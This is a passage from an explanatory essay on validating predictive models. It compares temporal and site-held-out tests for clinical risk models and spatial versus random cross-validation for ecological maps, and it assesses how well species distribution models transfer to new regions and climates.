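A correctly pooled mean may still not match the score at any site, so a study should also report each site's score and either τ or the standard deviation. Researchers should investigate the worst site separately. At the third centre, Baygin and colleagues would check the device, protocol, patients and labelling. Worst scores shouldn't be compared between studies with different numbers of sites, because the minimum tends to fall as sites are added.

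### Training on the past and testing on later data

A temporal split trains on earlier data and tests on later data from the same sites. It estimates how a model built now will perform at those sites over the next few years, provided that future changes resemble past ones. The split leaks information if any input was recorded after the time of prediction, such as a treatment ordered the next day, or if developers use the later period to tune the model or rescale the data. A patient admitted in 2022 and again in 2024 can appear in both the training and test sets, so if the claim concerns new patients, developers have to separate patients as well as dates.

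Changes in instruments over time can make a large difference to estimated accuracy. *Breath-Dx* (2026) tests models that screen for diseases with an electronic nose, a set of sensors that react to chemicals in the breath. On data collected at a different time, AUROC was on average 0.05 to 0.12 lower than under random cross-validation. The study calls temporal validation the minimum standard for this kind of device.

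A lower score on later data doesn't necessarily mean that the model has gone stale. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, used four rounds of a national household survey in Bangladesh, with 33,962 births, to predict which children would die before the age of five. They kept the inputs and the type of model fixed and changed only the split. These are the results for a small neural network:

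| Split | Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all rounds from 2011 to 2022 mixed | 6,793 births, 258 deaths | 0.775 |
| Train on 2011 and 2014, test on 2022 | 11,538 births, 355 deaths | 0.730 |
| Random, within 2022 only | 2,308 births, 71 deaths | 0.669 |

Most of the 0.045 gap in AUROC between the first two rows came from which births were in each test set, and training on older data did little harm. Fahim and colleagues compared the two models on the 2,387 births that appear in both test sets, and the AUROCs differed by only 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.012 to 0.022. AUROC was higher on the mixed test set because it included births from earlier rounds, when deaths were easier to predict. Child mortality had fallen by 2022, and the researchers think that household circumstances had become a weaker guide to which children die.

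The low score in the last row has a similar explanation. On the 2,308 births in both test sets, the model trained on 2011 and 2014 did about as well as the one trained within 2022. Random splits within the 2011 and 2014 rounds gave 0.768 and 0.753, so a random split within one year can give a higher or lower estimate than the temporal split.

The choice of split still matters to a health planner. If community health workers can visit the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk, the temporal test implies that they will visit 7.6 children for each one who would die. Across the splits, this figure ranges from 5.6 to 11.0, so a planner who used the most favourable estimate could hire about half the staff that the least favourable one calls for. The temporal estimate is the best guide because it measures the model's performance on a later population, which is how the model would be used.

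### Three designs on the same surgical patients

Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) compared random, site-held-out and temporal tests on one dataset in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*. The dataset covers 35,702 surgical stays between January 2021 and March 2025 at three Japanese hospitals belonging to Nippon Medical School. The models estimate the risk of a serious complication within 30 days, such as an infection, a second operation or death. Such complications occurred in 10.9% of stays. The table gives the range across three types of model, all using data from before, during and shortly after surgery.

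| Split | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 80% training and 20% test | 0.808 to 0.825 | 0.887 to 0.954 |
| One hospital held out at a time, pooled | 0.810 to 0.817 | 0.875 to 0.902 |
| Train on 2021 to 2023, test on 2024 to March 2025 | 0.826 to 0.838 | 1.000 to 1.048 |

Holding out a hospital made almost no difference to how well the models ranked patients, probably because the hospitals are so alike. They belong to one academic network, share a payment system, and had complication rates between 9.7% and 11.8%. Nishino and colleagues call this test "semiexternal". The temporal test gave the highest AUROC, but it used different patients from the other two tests, and later patients may have been easier to rank. The study has no comparison on shared patients like the one from Bangladesh.

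The temporal and site-held-out splits gave different estimates of calibration. In later years at the same hospitals, the predicted risks were close to right. At hospitals not in the training data, the risks were on average too high and too extreme. At the smallest of these hospitals, however, the logistic regression model's estimates were not extreme enough (a calibration slope of 1.238). The researchers conclude that a new hospital should recalibrate the models on its own patients before using the probabilities.

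The 95% interval for the best AUROC in the hospital-held-out test runs from 0.809 to 0.824. This interval reflects uncertainty about patients at these three hospitals and is far too narrow for a fourth hospital. The largest hospital also supplies 57% of the pooled predictions, so it dominates the pooled score. The tuning procedure may have affected the result too. Nishino and colleagues kept the held-out hospital out of every choice, but they chose model settings with random folds across the two training hospitals, which favours settings that work well on a mixture of known hospitals. Holding out one of those two hospitals during tuning would have matched the purpose of the test better, but each tuning model would have been trained on only one hospital.

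A larger Swedish study also found little loss of performance at held-out hospitals. In *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, Dippel, Yu and colleagues (2025) predicted death and unplanned readmission for 42,820 patients from six hospitals in one region. They trained on four hospitals, tested on all six, and describe performance as consistent across the training and held-out hospitals. They picked one small and one medium-sized hospital to hold out. They assigned patients to the hospital where doctors first diagnosed heart failure during a stay, so some held-out patients may have earlier records from a training hospital. Both studies suggest that models can transfer well within one health system, but neither tested transfer to a different one.

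### A new site in a later year

A vendor that sells a model to new hospitals faces changes in both site and time. To estimate performance there, developers train on earlier data from some sites and test on later data from another. If the score falls, the cause could be the new site, the later period or both. Developers can separate these effects by also testing on later data from the training sites and on earlier data from the new site.

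Splitting by both site and time takes a lot of data. If Nishino and colleagues had held out their largest hospital and trained only on stays from 2021 to 2023, they would have had about 11,000 of the 35,702 stays left, assuming admissions were spread evenly over time.

Privacy protections can also make it harder to split records precisely by date. MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records from Boston, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount and gives only a three-year period. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) uses these periods to test a model of deaths in intensive care. Its developers used patients from the 2008 to 2016 groups for all training, tuning and recalibration. They tested the model on 6,142 stays from the 2017 to 2019 group and 4,753 from the 2020 to 2022 group, and added a separate external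 validation. Each patient contributes one stay, so nobody appears in both the development and test data, but a stay near a boundary may belong to the neighbouring period.

### When the model will stay where it was built

Holding sites out is too pessimistic for some uses, as some developers object. If only the three centres in the constructed example will ever use the model, its accuracy on their patients is closer to 93% than to 76.7%. Recognising a centre's device then does no harm, because the device will still be there. Baygin and colleagues accept a mixed-site split for this purpose. Holding sites out also shrinks the training set. Leaving out the largest Japanese hospital removes more than half of the patients, whereas the final model would learn from all of them.

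But a random mixed-site split can overestimate accuracy even at the original sites. When predictions are pooled across hospitals, a model can score higher by telling the hospitals apart, as Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network did. Doctors rank patients within their own hospital, so the relevant scores are those computed within each hospital. Estimates from a random split also depend on equipment and habits staying the same, and a hospital that replaces its scanners may become something like a new site for the model.

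A better test for this use trains on the earlier years from every site, tests on the later years, and reports each site separately. Nishino and colleagues' temporal test is close to this, and its good calibration is reassuring for the three hospitals that supplied the data. If a fourth hospital asks to use the model, the developers need the results from the held-out hospitals, where the predicted risks were inaccurate.

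## How should a model-made map be validated when nearby places resemble each other?

People who map forest biomass, soil or land cover usually have measurements from a limited number of field plots. They match each plot with data that exist for every point on the map, such as satellite images, climate and terrain. Then they fit a model, often a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and use it to make predictions for the whole area, called the prediction domain. Map users want to know how large the errors are across this domain, but the plots rarely cover it evenly.

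Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, makes a map's accuracy hard to estimate. Forests a kilometre apart share rainfall, soil and often a history of logging, so they tend to hold similar amounts of wood. When map-makers split their plots at random, most test plots have a training plot close by, and a model can score well by reproducing the neighbour's value. If the correlation between test plots and their nearest training plots is 0.7, a rule that copies the neighbour's value, without satellite or climate data, reaches an R² of 0.49, where R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured values. Far from any plot, where the correlation has fallen to zero, the same rule has an R² of 0.

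### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured this effect using forest inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They computed aboveground biomass, the mass of the trees above the soil, for 1 km squares, and had 28,225 squares after filtering. Their random forest used 36 inputs, nine from the MODIS satellite instruments and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil.

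To see how far the resemblance between places extends, they used a variogram. It gives half the average squared difference between the values Z at places s and s+h, a distance h apart:

$$\gamma(h)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z(s)-Z(s+h))^2\bigr]$$

The curve rises with distance and levels off where places no longer resemble each other. It levelled off at about 120 km for biomass and at roughly 250 to 500 km for the inputs, so a randomly chosen test square had a great many training squares within those distances.

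The researchers compared random tenfold cross-validation with spatial cross-validation, which keeps test points away from training points. For the spatial version, they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| One spatial cluster held out at a time | 0.14 | 77.5 |
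| No model: predict the training average everywhere | n/a | 82.0 |

Typical error here means the root mean squared error (RMSE). The average forest held 296 tonnes per hectare. In the spatial test, a random forest model with 36 inputs did about 5% better than a constant guess.

A further test varied the distance between the test square and the training squares. The researchers picked one test square, removed every training square within a given radius, refitted the model and predicted the test square. They repeated this for 1,000 squares and 16 radii. R² was 0.50 with no exclusion zone, about 0.15 with a 50 km radius and close to zero beyond 100 km.

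Two checks suggest that the random forest scored well by using its inputs to identify roughly where each square was and predicting the biomass of nearby training squares. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every radius. Predicting the coordinates from the satellite and climate inputs gave a typical error of only about 25 km. Zech and colleagues' networks could similarly identify the hospital from an X-ray.

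Ploton and colleagues repeated the coordinates-only check on a published global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms). The map had a reported R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation, and coordinates alone gave 0.80. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites similar gaps between random and spatial cross-validation that Ludwig and colleagues (2023) found in global maps. For nematodes, R² was 0.46 under random and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation. For specific leaf area (a leaf's area divided by its dry mass), it was 0.62 and 0.30. The two random cross-validation figures for nematodes, 0.86 and 0.46, differ widely, presumably because the teams fitted and scored their models differently. R² is therefore a poor way to compare maps between studies, though the drop within one study is still informative.

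### The objection to separating test points

Roberts and colleagues (2017) recommended separating test points from training points. A test point within the autocorrelation range of a training point isn't an independent check, so a score that includes such points can hide overfitting. The most common way to separate them is spatial block cross-validation, in which map-makers divide the area into blocks and hold out all the data in one block at a time. Ecologists also use it widely for species distribution models.

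In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue against testing a map only at places far from the training plots. A map's accuracy is its average error over every place on it, and many of those places may be near a plot. A test that excludes them measures the error only for remote places. Holding out a block also removes its climate and terrain from the training data, so the model may be tested on conditions it has not seen, even though the full training set covers them. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to avoid this, because moving test points far enough away to be independent forces the model to extrapolate.

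(Ploton and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In the test with exclusion zones, they discarded any test square whose conditions fell outside the range left in the training data. They describe no such safeguard for the 44 clusters.)

Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument in a simulation. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they knew the correct value for every square kilometre. They drew 500 training points, fitted a random forest, and compared its real error over the whole map with the error that each validation method estimated. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points.

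Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points lay on a regular grid or at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. The two spatial methods, run with Ploton and colleagues' code, overestimated the error in all three designs, and the version with exclusion zones overestimated it severely.

Using a biomass map as the simulated truth is a limited weakness. Wadoux and colleagues argue that the map needs only to have spatial structure, which is fair if the aim is to compare methods for estimating error. But the map was made partly from MODIS images, and the simulation's inputs also included MODIS images. The map's values were therefore probably easier for the random forest to predict than biomass measured on the ground, so the simulation can't show that satellite data predict real biomass well.

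The two sides agree about clustered data more than their titles suggest. Plots in central Africa come from logging concessions and form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic for data clustered this way. So the R² of 0.53 from random cross-validation is too high for the African map as a whole, while 0.14 is too low for places next to a plot. Ploton and colleagues also published a map that gives each place the R² they had measured at its distance from the nearest plot, which is more useful than either number.

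Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, traces much of the disagreement to the difference between the accuracy of a particular map over a particular area and how well a model would do in a region with no training data. Spatial cross-validation can give an indication of the second, but it generally isn't a valid statistical estimate of the first. Wadoux and colleagues would object that Ploton and colleagues reported error statistics for a map, whatever they said about the model, and that nobody has defined what validating a "mapping model" means.

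### Accuracy from a random sample of the map

Wadoux and colleagues recommend probability sampling. After making the map, researchers choose new check points by a random procedure that gives every place a known, non-zero chance of selection, then check what is there. Statisticians call the resulting estimate of the map's accuracy design-based, because it relies only on the sampling design and assumes nothing about how errors vary over the landscape.

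Spatial autocorrelation doesn't bias an estimate of map accuracy from a simple random sample of the mapped area. If 30% of the area lies close to a training plot, about 30% of the sample will too, and those points should count because people will also use the map there.

The chance of selection doesn't have to be equal everywhere, but the calculation has to account for it. Suppose a map shows forest on 90% of an area and clearing on the other 10%. The mapped forest is right 95% of the time and the mapped clearing 60% of the time. An assessor who wants to know about both classes checks 100 random points in each, and finds 95 and 60 of them correct. The unweighted accuracy is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. But each check point in the forest stands for nine times as much land as one in the clearings, so the estimate for the whole map has to weight each class by its share of the area:

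$$\hat A=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h = 0.90\times 0.95+0.10\times 0.60=0.915$$

Here W is the share of the area that the map assigns to class h, and p̂ is the share of that class's check points that are correct. The map is right for about 91.5% of the area, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 check points would give about the same margin for the whole map, but only about 20 would fall in mapped clearings, so the margin for that class would be about 21 percentage points instead of 10.

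If forest and clearing are the only classes, the same 200 points indicate that 5% of the mapped forest, or 4.5% of the total area, is really clearing. The map correctly shows another 6% of the area as clearing, so real clearing covers 10.5% of the area and the map shows only 57% of it. This figure is rough because it depends on the five wrong points in the forest. A map that showed forest everywhere would be right for 89.5% of the area, so an overall accuracy of 91.5% is poor evidence that the map is useful for monitoring deforestation.

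### Estimating accuracy without a random sample

Often, map-makers cannot afford a new sample, or their plots come from many old surveys with no common design. They then have to estimate accuracy from their training data.

One option is to approximate the area weights. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, ran an ordinary random cross-validation and weighted each error in inverse proportion to the sampling density around it. This method relies on estimated selection probabilities, whereas those of a designed sample are known. The team, which included all four researchers behind the 2021 paper against spatial cross-validation, tested it on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with about 5,000 training points in five layouts and 100 repeats of each.

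Weighted cross-validation was less biased than spatial blocks in all but one layout, though some bias remained where the samples were strongly clustered. The exception copied the layout of Ploton and colleagues' African data, shifted to Europe and enlarged to fit. In that layout, random and weighted cross-validation were both strongly optimistic, and spatial blocks came closest to the real accuracy, though they were biased too. This seems to me the most useful result in the dispute, because it comes from critics of spatial cross-validation and supports Ploton and colleagues' suspicion of random splits for data laid out like theirs. For such data, de Bruin and colleagues advise collecting more samples or mapping a smaller area.

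Another option is to rearrange the folds so that the test is as hard as the real task. Milà and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this by matching distances. Their method left out one point at a time, which is slow for large datasets, and *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to work with a small number of folds, in a procedure called k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching.

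1. For every place on the map, measure the distance to the nearest training point. The distribution of these distances, G, describes the real task. If half the map lies more than 80 km from a plot, for example, half the predictions have to bridge at least that distance.
2. For every training point, measure the distance to the nearest other training point. If these distances aren't significantly shorter than the ones in G, the training points aren't clustered, and the procedure returns ordinary random folds.
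3. Otherwise, group the training points into q geographic clusters and merge these into k folds. Repeat this for many values of q, from a few large clusters up to as many clusters as there are points.
4. For each arrangement, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds. This gives a distribution G*, which describes the test.
5. Choose the arrangement whose test distances are most like the real ones, meaning the one with the smallest gap W between the two curves:

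$$W=\int \bigl|G^{*}(r)-G(r)\bigr|\,dr$$

G(r) is the share of places on the map with a training point within distance r, and G*(r) is the same share for held-out points. W is the area between the two curves, in units of distance. In an illustration on the Iberian peninsula, W was about 205 km with two clusters, because the held-out points were much farther from the training data than most places on the map. It fell to 19 km with 21 clusters, the number the procedure would choose, and rose again to 40 km with 99, by which point the test had become too easy.

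In simulations with 100 training points, the estimates were reasonably reliable for all five layouts tested, from regular grids to strong clusters. With 4,000 strongly clustered points, the new version took 1.2 minutes to assign the folds and train the models, while the old version took 4.8 days.

*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) combines the two ideas by weighting the test cases so that their distances and environmental conditions match those of the prediction domain.

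### Places unlike any training plot

Weighting or rearranging the data cannot test a model under conditions that the data don't contain. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, give the extreme case in which all the plots lie in a single cluster. The longest distance between a test and a training point is then the width of the cluster, so these data can't be used to test a prediction a thousand kilometres away. A handful of clusters provides some long distances, but too few independent examples of them.

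A model calibrated in one forest can perform poorly in another that looks similar to a non-specialist. *How reliable are remote sensing maps calibrated over large areas?* (2024) reports on models of basal area, the combined cross-section of all tree trunks on a hectare. Models for three individual forests explained 80% to 87% of the variation in their own forest but less than 50% in other datasets. In some cases R² was negative, meaning that the model's squared errors were larger than those from using the average of the field measurements as every prediction.

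Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose marking the area of the map where the accuracy estimate applies, which they call the area of applicability. They compute it from the inputs alone, so it requires no new field measurements.

1. Put all inputs on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the fitted model, so that a difference in rainfall counts for more than a difference in slope if the model relies more on rainfall.
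3. For each place on the map, find the training point with the most similar inputs and compute the distance d between them in this weighted space.
4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index. In their example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. This place differs more from its closest match than two training points typically differ from each other.
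5. Compute the same index for every training point, using only points in other cross-validation folds. The preprint sets the threshold at the value that 95% of training points don't exceed. Places above the threshold are outside the area of applicability.

The area where the error estimate applies depends on how the test folds are chosen. Under random folds, nearly every training point has a close match in another fold, so the threshold is low and the area is small. Spatial folds give a higher error estimate that applies over a larger area. Publishing a low error from random folds with a map of the whole region therefore implies that the error applies more widely than the test supports.

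Meyer and Pebesma tested the threshold in 972 simulated mapping tasks across Europe. Within the area of applicability, the real error agreed with the cross-validation estimate. The average difference was 0.002, for a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1 in their illustrated case. Outside the area, the real error was considerably higher.

A random forest's own uncertainty measures would not have shown this. People often use the spread between the trees' predictions, but when an input goes beyond its range in the training data, each tree keeps returning the value it gives at the edge of that range, so the spread stays the same however far beyond it the input goes.

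The index can detect only differences in the inputs that the model uses. If forests in two regions have the same climate and look the same from above, but people have logged only one of them, a model trained on the unlogged forest will be wrong in the logged one even though the index is low. Detecting this problem, called concept shift, requires measurements from the new region.

### Four sampling designs

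In May 2026, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer extended Wadoux and colleagues' Amazon simulation. They used the same biomass map as the truth and the same number of inputs, and placed the training points in four ways. For each placement, they compared the error estimates from random folds, spatial blocks and distance-matched folds with the real error. They repeated the process 100 times.

| Training points | Test distances with random folds | Test distances with spatial blocks | Error estimate from matched folds |
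|---|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole area | About right | Too long | Reliable |
| Missing from some parts | Too short | Too long | Reliable |
| In clusters | Too short | Too long | Reliable |
| All in a different region | Too short | Closer than with random folds | Too optimistic |

Linnenbrink and colleagues place the four designs on a continuum from interpolation to extrapolation, and most real datasets lie somewhere in the middle. Distance matching worked there because it adapts to the layout of the points, producing something like random folds when they are spread evenly and something like spatial blocks when they are clustered.

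In the last design, both this method and spatial blocks underestimated the map's errors. Their folds reproduced the long distances to the new region better than random folds did, but not its unfamiliar conditions. Restricting both the map and its accuracy claim to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true errors, but it left large parts of the new region blank, which is a problem for anyone who needs a map of that region.

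Developers of the matching method and of the area of applicability ran this simulation, which covers one region, one variable and one type of model. I would put more weight on its findings that random folds work for evenly spread data and that every method struggles with large gaps, because de Bruin and colleagues found much the same pattern although they favour a different method. Linnenbrink and colleagues accept only a design-based sample as unbiased and recommend the other methods when no such sample exists.

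### What published maps do

Land-cover mapping has the strongest tradition of checking maps against random samples. An analyst can often tell forest from cropland in a detailed image, so a random sample doesn't require sending people to remote places. Wadoux and colleagues cite probability-based designs from 2012 for validating global land-cover maps, and a 2019 study that applied the approach to a global biomass map. Rolf mentions further examples of global maps validated this way but says the practice is far from standard.

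Biomass and soil maps are harder to validate, because someone has to measure trees or dig. Researchers often compare a new biomass map with field plots and earlier maps. *Improving aboveground biomass maps of tropical dry forests*, for example, reports an R² of 0.44 on its validation plots, against 0.32 and 0.17 for two earlier maps. The plots lie within the study's three sites, so the comparison probably favours the new map and doesn't test it elsewhere.

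Global ecological maps rely on even weaker evidence. None of the global studies that Meyer and Pebesma discuss in their 2022 paper used a probability sample. Most merged existing data, which came largely from Europe and North America and clustered around well-studied places. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, most studies in ecology and the geosciences still choose their model by cross-validation alone, and often use the same cross-validation to report the final accuracy. Some recent studies cite Wadoux and colleagues' paper to justify random folds, but the paper doesn't support using them on clustered data, where they overestimated accuracy in its simulation.

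These errors can also pass from one map to the next. Several global maps, including the nematode map, used a global soil map as an input, and that soil map had itself used modelled climate maps. Meyer and Pebesma point out that each team treated the earlier predictions as true values, because the maps didn't mark where nobody could assess the quality of the predictions.

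## Do species distribution models hold in new regions and future climates?

Ecologists build a species distribution model from the climate, and sometimes the soil or habitat, at places where the species has been recorded and at comparison places. They fit a statistical model that gives each combination of conditions a suitability score. Given a climate map, the model can then map where the species could live, including on another continent or in the climate expected in 2070. Transferability is how well the model predicts in places and periods from which it had no records. In Linnenbrink and colleagues' simulation, transfer was the case in which every kind of cross-validation they compared overestimated accuracy.

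### The conditions a species tolerates and the ones it occupies

A species' fundamental niche is the set of conditions in which it could persist, and its realised niche is the set in which it actually lives. Raes and Aguirre-Gutiérrez (2018) point out in *A Modeling Framework to Estimate and Project Species Distributions* that presence records come from the realised niche, so a model trained on them learns the realised niche.

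Suppose a plant can grow at average temperatures from 5 to 20 °C, but a stronger competitor excludes it from every site above 14 °C. A model fitted to records of the plant will put its upper limit at 14 °C. On an island without the competitor, the plant may thrive at 18 °C, although the model predicts that such sites are unsuitable. This is concept shift, because the chance of finding the plant at a given temperature differs between the two regions.

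Barriers cause similar errors in models. Cane toads have been spreading across Australia since people introduced them in 1935. *The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010) warns that a survey site without toads may be unsuitable for them or may just lie beyond the invasion front.

The records also contain no information about climates that the study region lacks. As Hijmans (2006) notes, the climate requirements a model infers for a species depend on the climates now available on the landscape. If no site is warmer than 20 °C, the algorithm alone determines the prediction at 25 °C. MaxEnt, a popular program for these models, by default uses the suitability estimated at the edge of the data for all conditions beyond it.

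### Moving a model between continents

Invasive species allow a direct test, because their native and introduced ranges are geographically separate. Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2020), in *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species*, combined 65 studies that made this test, covering 235 species. They converted every accuracy measure to a scale from 0 to 10, on which an AUROC of 0.8 becomes 8 and chance is 5. Models fitted in the native range averaged 9.39 there and 6.64 in the introduced range. Models for birds and mammals transferred best, at 7.33. Models for aquatic species scored 4.79, about chance, though only nine studies covered those species.

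Models fitted in a species' introduced range and tested in its native range did about as badly as models transferred in the usual direction, from native to introduced, although the evidence is thinner (72 models against 441). A model's score in the range where it was fitted only weakly predicted its score in the other range. Each extra point where it was fitted went with about a third of a point more in the other range (95% interval 0.05 to 0.63).

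Some of the gap probably comes from how most studies compute the home score, which is by cross-validation within one range. In a follow-up, *Biological invasions reveal how niche change affects the transferability*, Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2022) found that models transfer worse when a species occupies different conditions in its new range, but that a shortage of presence records had a stronger effect. Nguyen and Leung (2022) note that researchers build these models in widely different ways and have not agreed on whether they transfer.

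In 2018, Yates and colleagues published a list of 12 obstacles to transferring models, drawn up by 50 experts. The obstacles include differences between groups of organisms, the effect of model choice, and the difficulty of separating geographic distance from differences in climate. Studies are also hard to compare because there is no agreed measure of transferability. Their review found no clear link between transferability and geographic closeness.

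Climate similarity seems a better guide, but the evidence on it also conflicts. Qiao (2018) divided Eurasia into six regions, fitted 11 algorithms to data from one to five of them, and tested on the rest. Scores fell as the test environments became more novel, and with data from only one region, no algorithm recovered the conditions the species could tolerate. Liu and colleagues' 2020 review found no clear effect of climate similarity, but it used only a yes-or-no label taken from each study, which may be too crude to detect an effect.

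### Old records against new surveys

Repeat surveys can test whether species distribution models hold over time. Rapacciuolo, Roy and colleagues (2012), in *Climatic Associations of British Species Distributions Show Good Transferability in Time*, used national atlases that mapped 1,823 species of British plants, birds and butterflies in 10 km squares. They fitted ten kinds of climate-based distribution model to the older atlas and used them to predict the newer one, 20 to 40 years later. The average AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.76, still fair by the usual rule of thumb.

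On average, 87% of the map squares had kept the same status, occupied or empty, since the old map. The models were right on 75% of those squares, but on only 51% of the squares that had changed, where guessing would give 50%. Their combined accuracy was about 72%, whereas copying the old map would have been right for 87% of squares. On changed squares, the models were right 55% of the time for species with expanding ranges and 48% of the time for species with shrinking ranges, which concern conservation planners most.

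Rapacciuolo and colleagues suggest that their models left out some causes of change, especially habitat loss, for which no early data existed. Uneven recording also makes the comparison less reliable, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The bird surveys were thorough, yet predicted changes in birds' range sizes still correlated only weakly with the observed ones (0.35 to 0.45).

Adding geology and terrain to the inputs raised the AUROC in both periods but lowered accuracy on the squares that changed. A team choosing inputs by AUROC, even on the later data, would therefore have picked the model that was worse at predicting change.

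Two other studies address weaknesses of resurveys. *A retrospective approach for evaluating ecological niche modeling transferability over time*, on Mexican rodents, checks whether the records from the two periods are comparable before judging the algorithms. It fits models to each period's records under the same climate, and if the two maps agree by less than 70%, the difference comes from the records. *Field validation of multiple species distribution models shows variation in performance* tests models of the mosquito *Aedes albopictus* at the edge of its range by sampling where they disagree. This is an efficient way to tell the models apart, but the sites aren't a random sample of the map, so they can't be used to estimate its overall accuracy.

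### Why AUROC rises when the map gets bigger

Many surveys record only where a species was found. Modellers then compare these presence records with background points, which are drawn from the study area whether or not the species lives there. AUROC is then the probability that the model scores a random presence record higher than a random background point, so it depends on where the background points are.

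Suppose a model of a forest bird has an AUROC of 0.70 against background points from the forest region. The modeller extends the study area into a desert, and half the background points now fall there, all with lower scores than any presence. The AUROC becomes

$$0.5\times 0.70+0.5\times 1.00=0.85$$

If 90% of the points fall in the desert, it is 0.97. The model is no better at telling good forest from bad.

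The measure also favours rare species. If a species occupies a share *a* of the area and its records are spread evenly over that share, even a perfect map cannot do better than

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=(1-a)+\frac{a}{2}=1-\frac{a}{2}$$

because a background point inside the occupied area is a coin toss against a presence. The ceiling is 0.99 for a species that occupies 2% of the area and 0.80 for one that occupies 40%. Comparing AUROCs between species, or between study areas of different sizes, can therefore mislead.

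Elith and colleagues' work on the cane toad shows how this can lead to the wrong choice of model. They fitted MaxEnt with smooth response curves, varied the data, and compared each version's forecast for a much hotter Australia with that of a physiological model. The physiological model is independent of distribution records and uses the toad's heat tolerance and its tadpoles' need for ponds.

| Background points | Extra weight for isolated records | Cross-validated AUROC | Correlation with physiological forecast |
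|---|---|---|---|
| Area the toads could have reached | Yes | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| All of Australia | Yes | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| All of Australia | No | 0.95 | 0.44 |

The version with the highest AUROC agreed least with the physiological forecast. Across all 24 versions, from four types of model, cross-validated AUROC was almost unrelated to this agreement (correlation −0.2). The physiological forecast is also a prediction rather than an observation, although its model predicts the toad's current range well.

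### Checking for conditions outside the fitted range

Elith and colleagues also added a warning map called the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS) to MaxEnt. It scores each place by how well its conditions fall within those of the reference points, which are the presence points and the background or absence points used to fit the model.

1. For each variable, find the share of reference points with a lower value and the share with a higher one. If the place lies within the range, its score is twice the smaller share, in percent. The score is 100 at the median and close to 0 at the extremes.
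2. If the place lies outside the range, the score is minus its distance beyond the edge, as a percentage of the width of the range.
3. The MESS value is the lowest score among the variables.

Suppose the reference points have summer temperatures from 15 to 30 °C and yearly rainfall from 400 to 1,400 mm.

| Place | Temperature | Rainfall | Temperature score | Rainfall score | MESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
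| A | 33 °C, 3 °C above the maximum | 900 mm, the median | −20 | 100 | −20 |
| B | 28 °C, 5% of points are hotter | 500 mm, 10% of points are drier | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Place A gets a negative MESS value because of its temperature. Place B passes, but there may be no reference point that is both hot and dry. MESS compares each variable separately, so it misses new combinations, and Elith and colleagues advise also checking whether the correlations between variables have changed. The area of applicability would be more likely to flag place B because it combines all the variables. None of these checks can detect a missing competitor.

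Every cane-toad forecast required some extrapolation. The extrapolation was most extreme for models fitted with surveyed absences, which covered only a small part of the continent. Some of these models, especially the generalised linear models (a standard form of regression), predicted suitable land along the southern coast, unlike the physiological model and most other versions. A manager can use the MESS map to blank out such areas or to decide which parts of a forecast to examine first.

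### Do simple models transfer better?

A flexible model can fit patterns in the training region that don't recur elsewhere, so ecologists often recommend simple ones. Liu and colleagues' 2020 review partly supports this. Models with more input variables transferred worse, and neither MaxEnt nor averages of several models had an advantage over other techniques. For the cane toad, smoothing the MaxEnt curves raised the correlation with the physiological forecast from 0.30 to 0.78, although the cross-validated AUROC fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79. But the correlations for the generalised linear models, which can fit only straight lines and simple curves, were only 0.43 to 0.59.

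The British resurvey also gave mixed results. A crude method that draws a box around the climates where a species occurs had the highest AUROC for 3 of the 1,823 species, yet it did best on the changed squares for 39% of all the species. The 39% figure probably overstates the method's skill, because it tends to mark too much land as suitable and so is right about many squares that a spreading species gains. The choice of method explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy on changed squares, while differences between species explained 34%.

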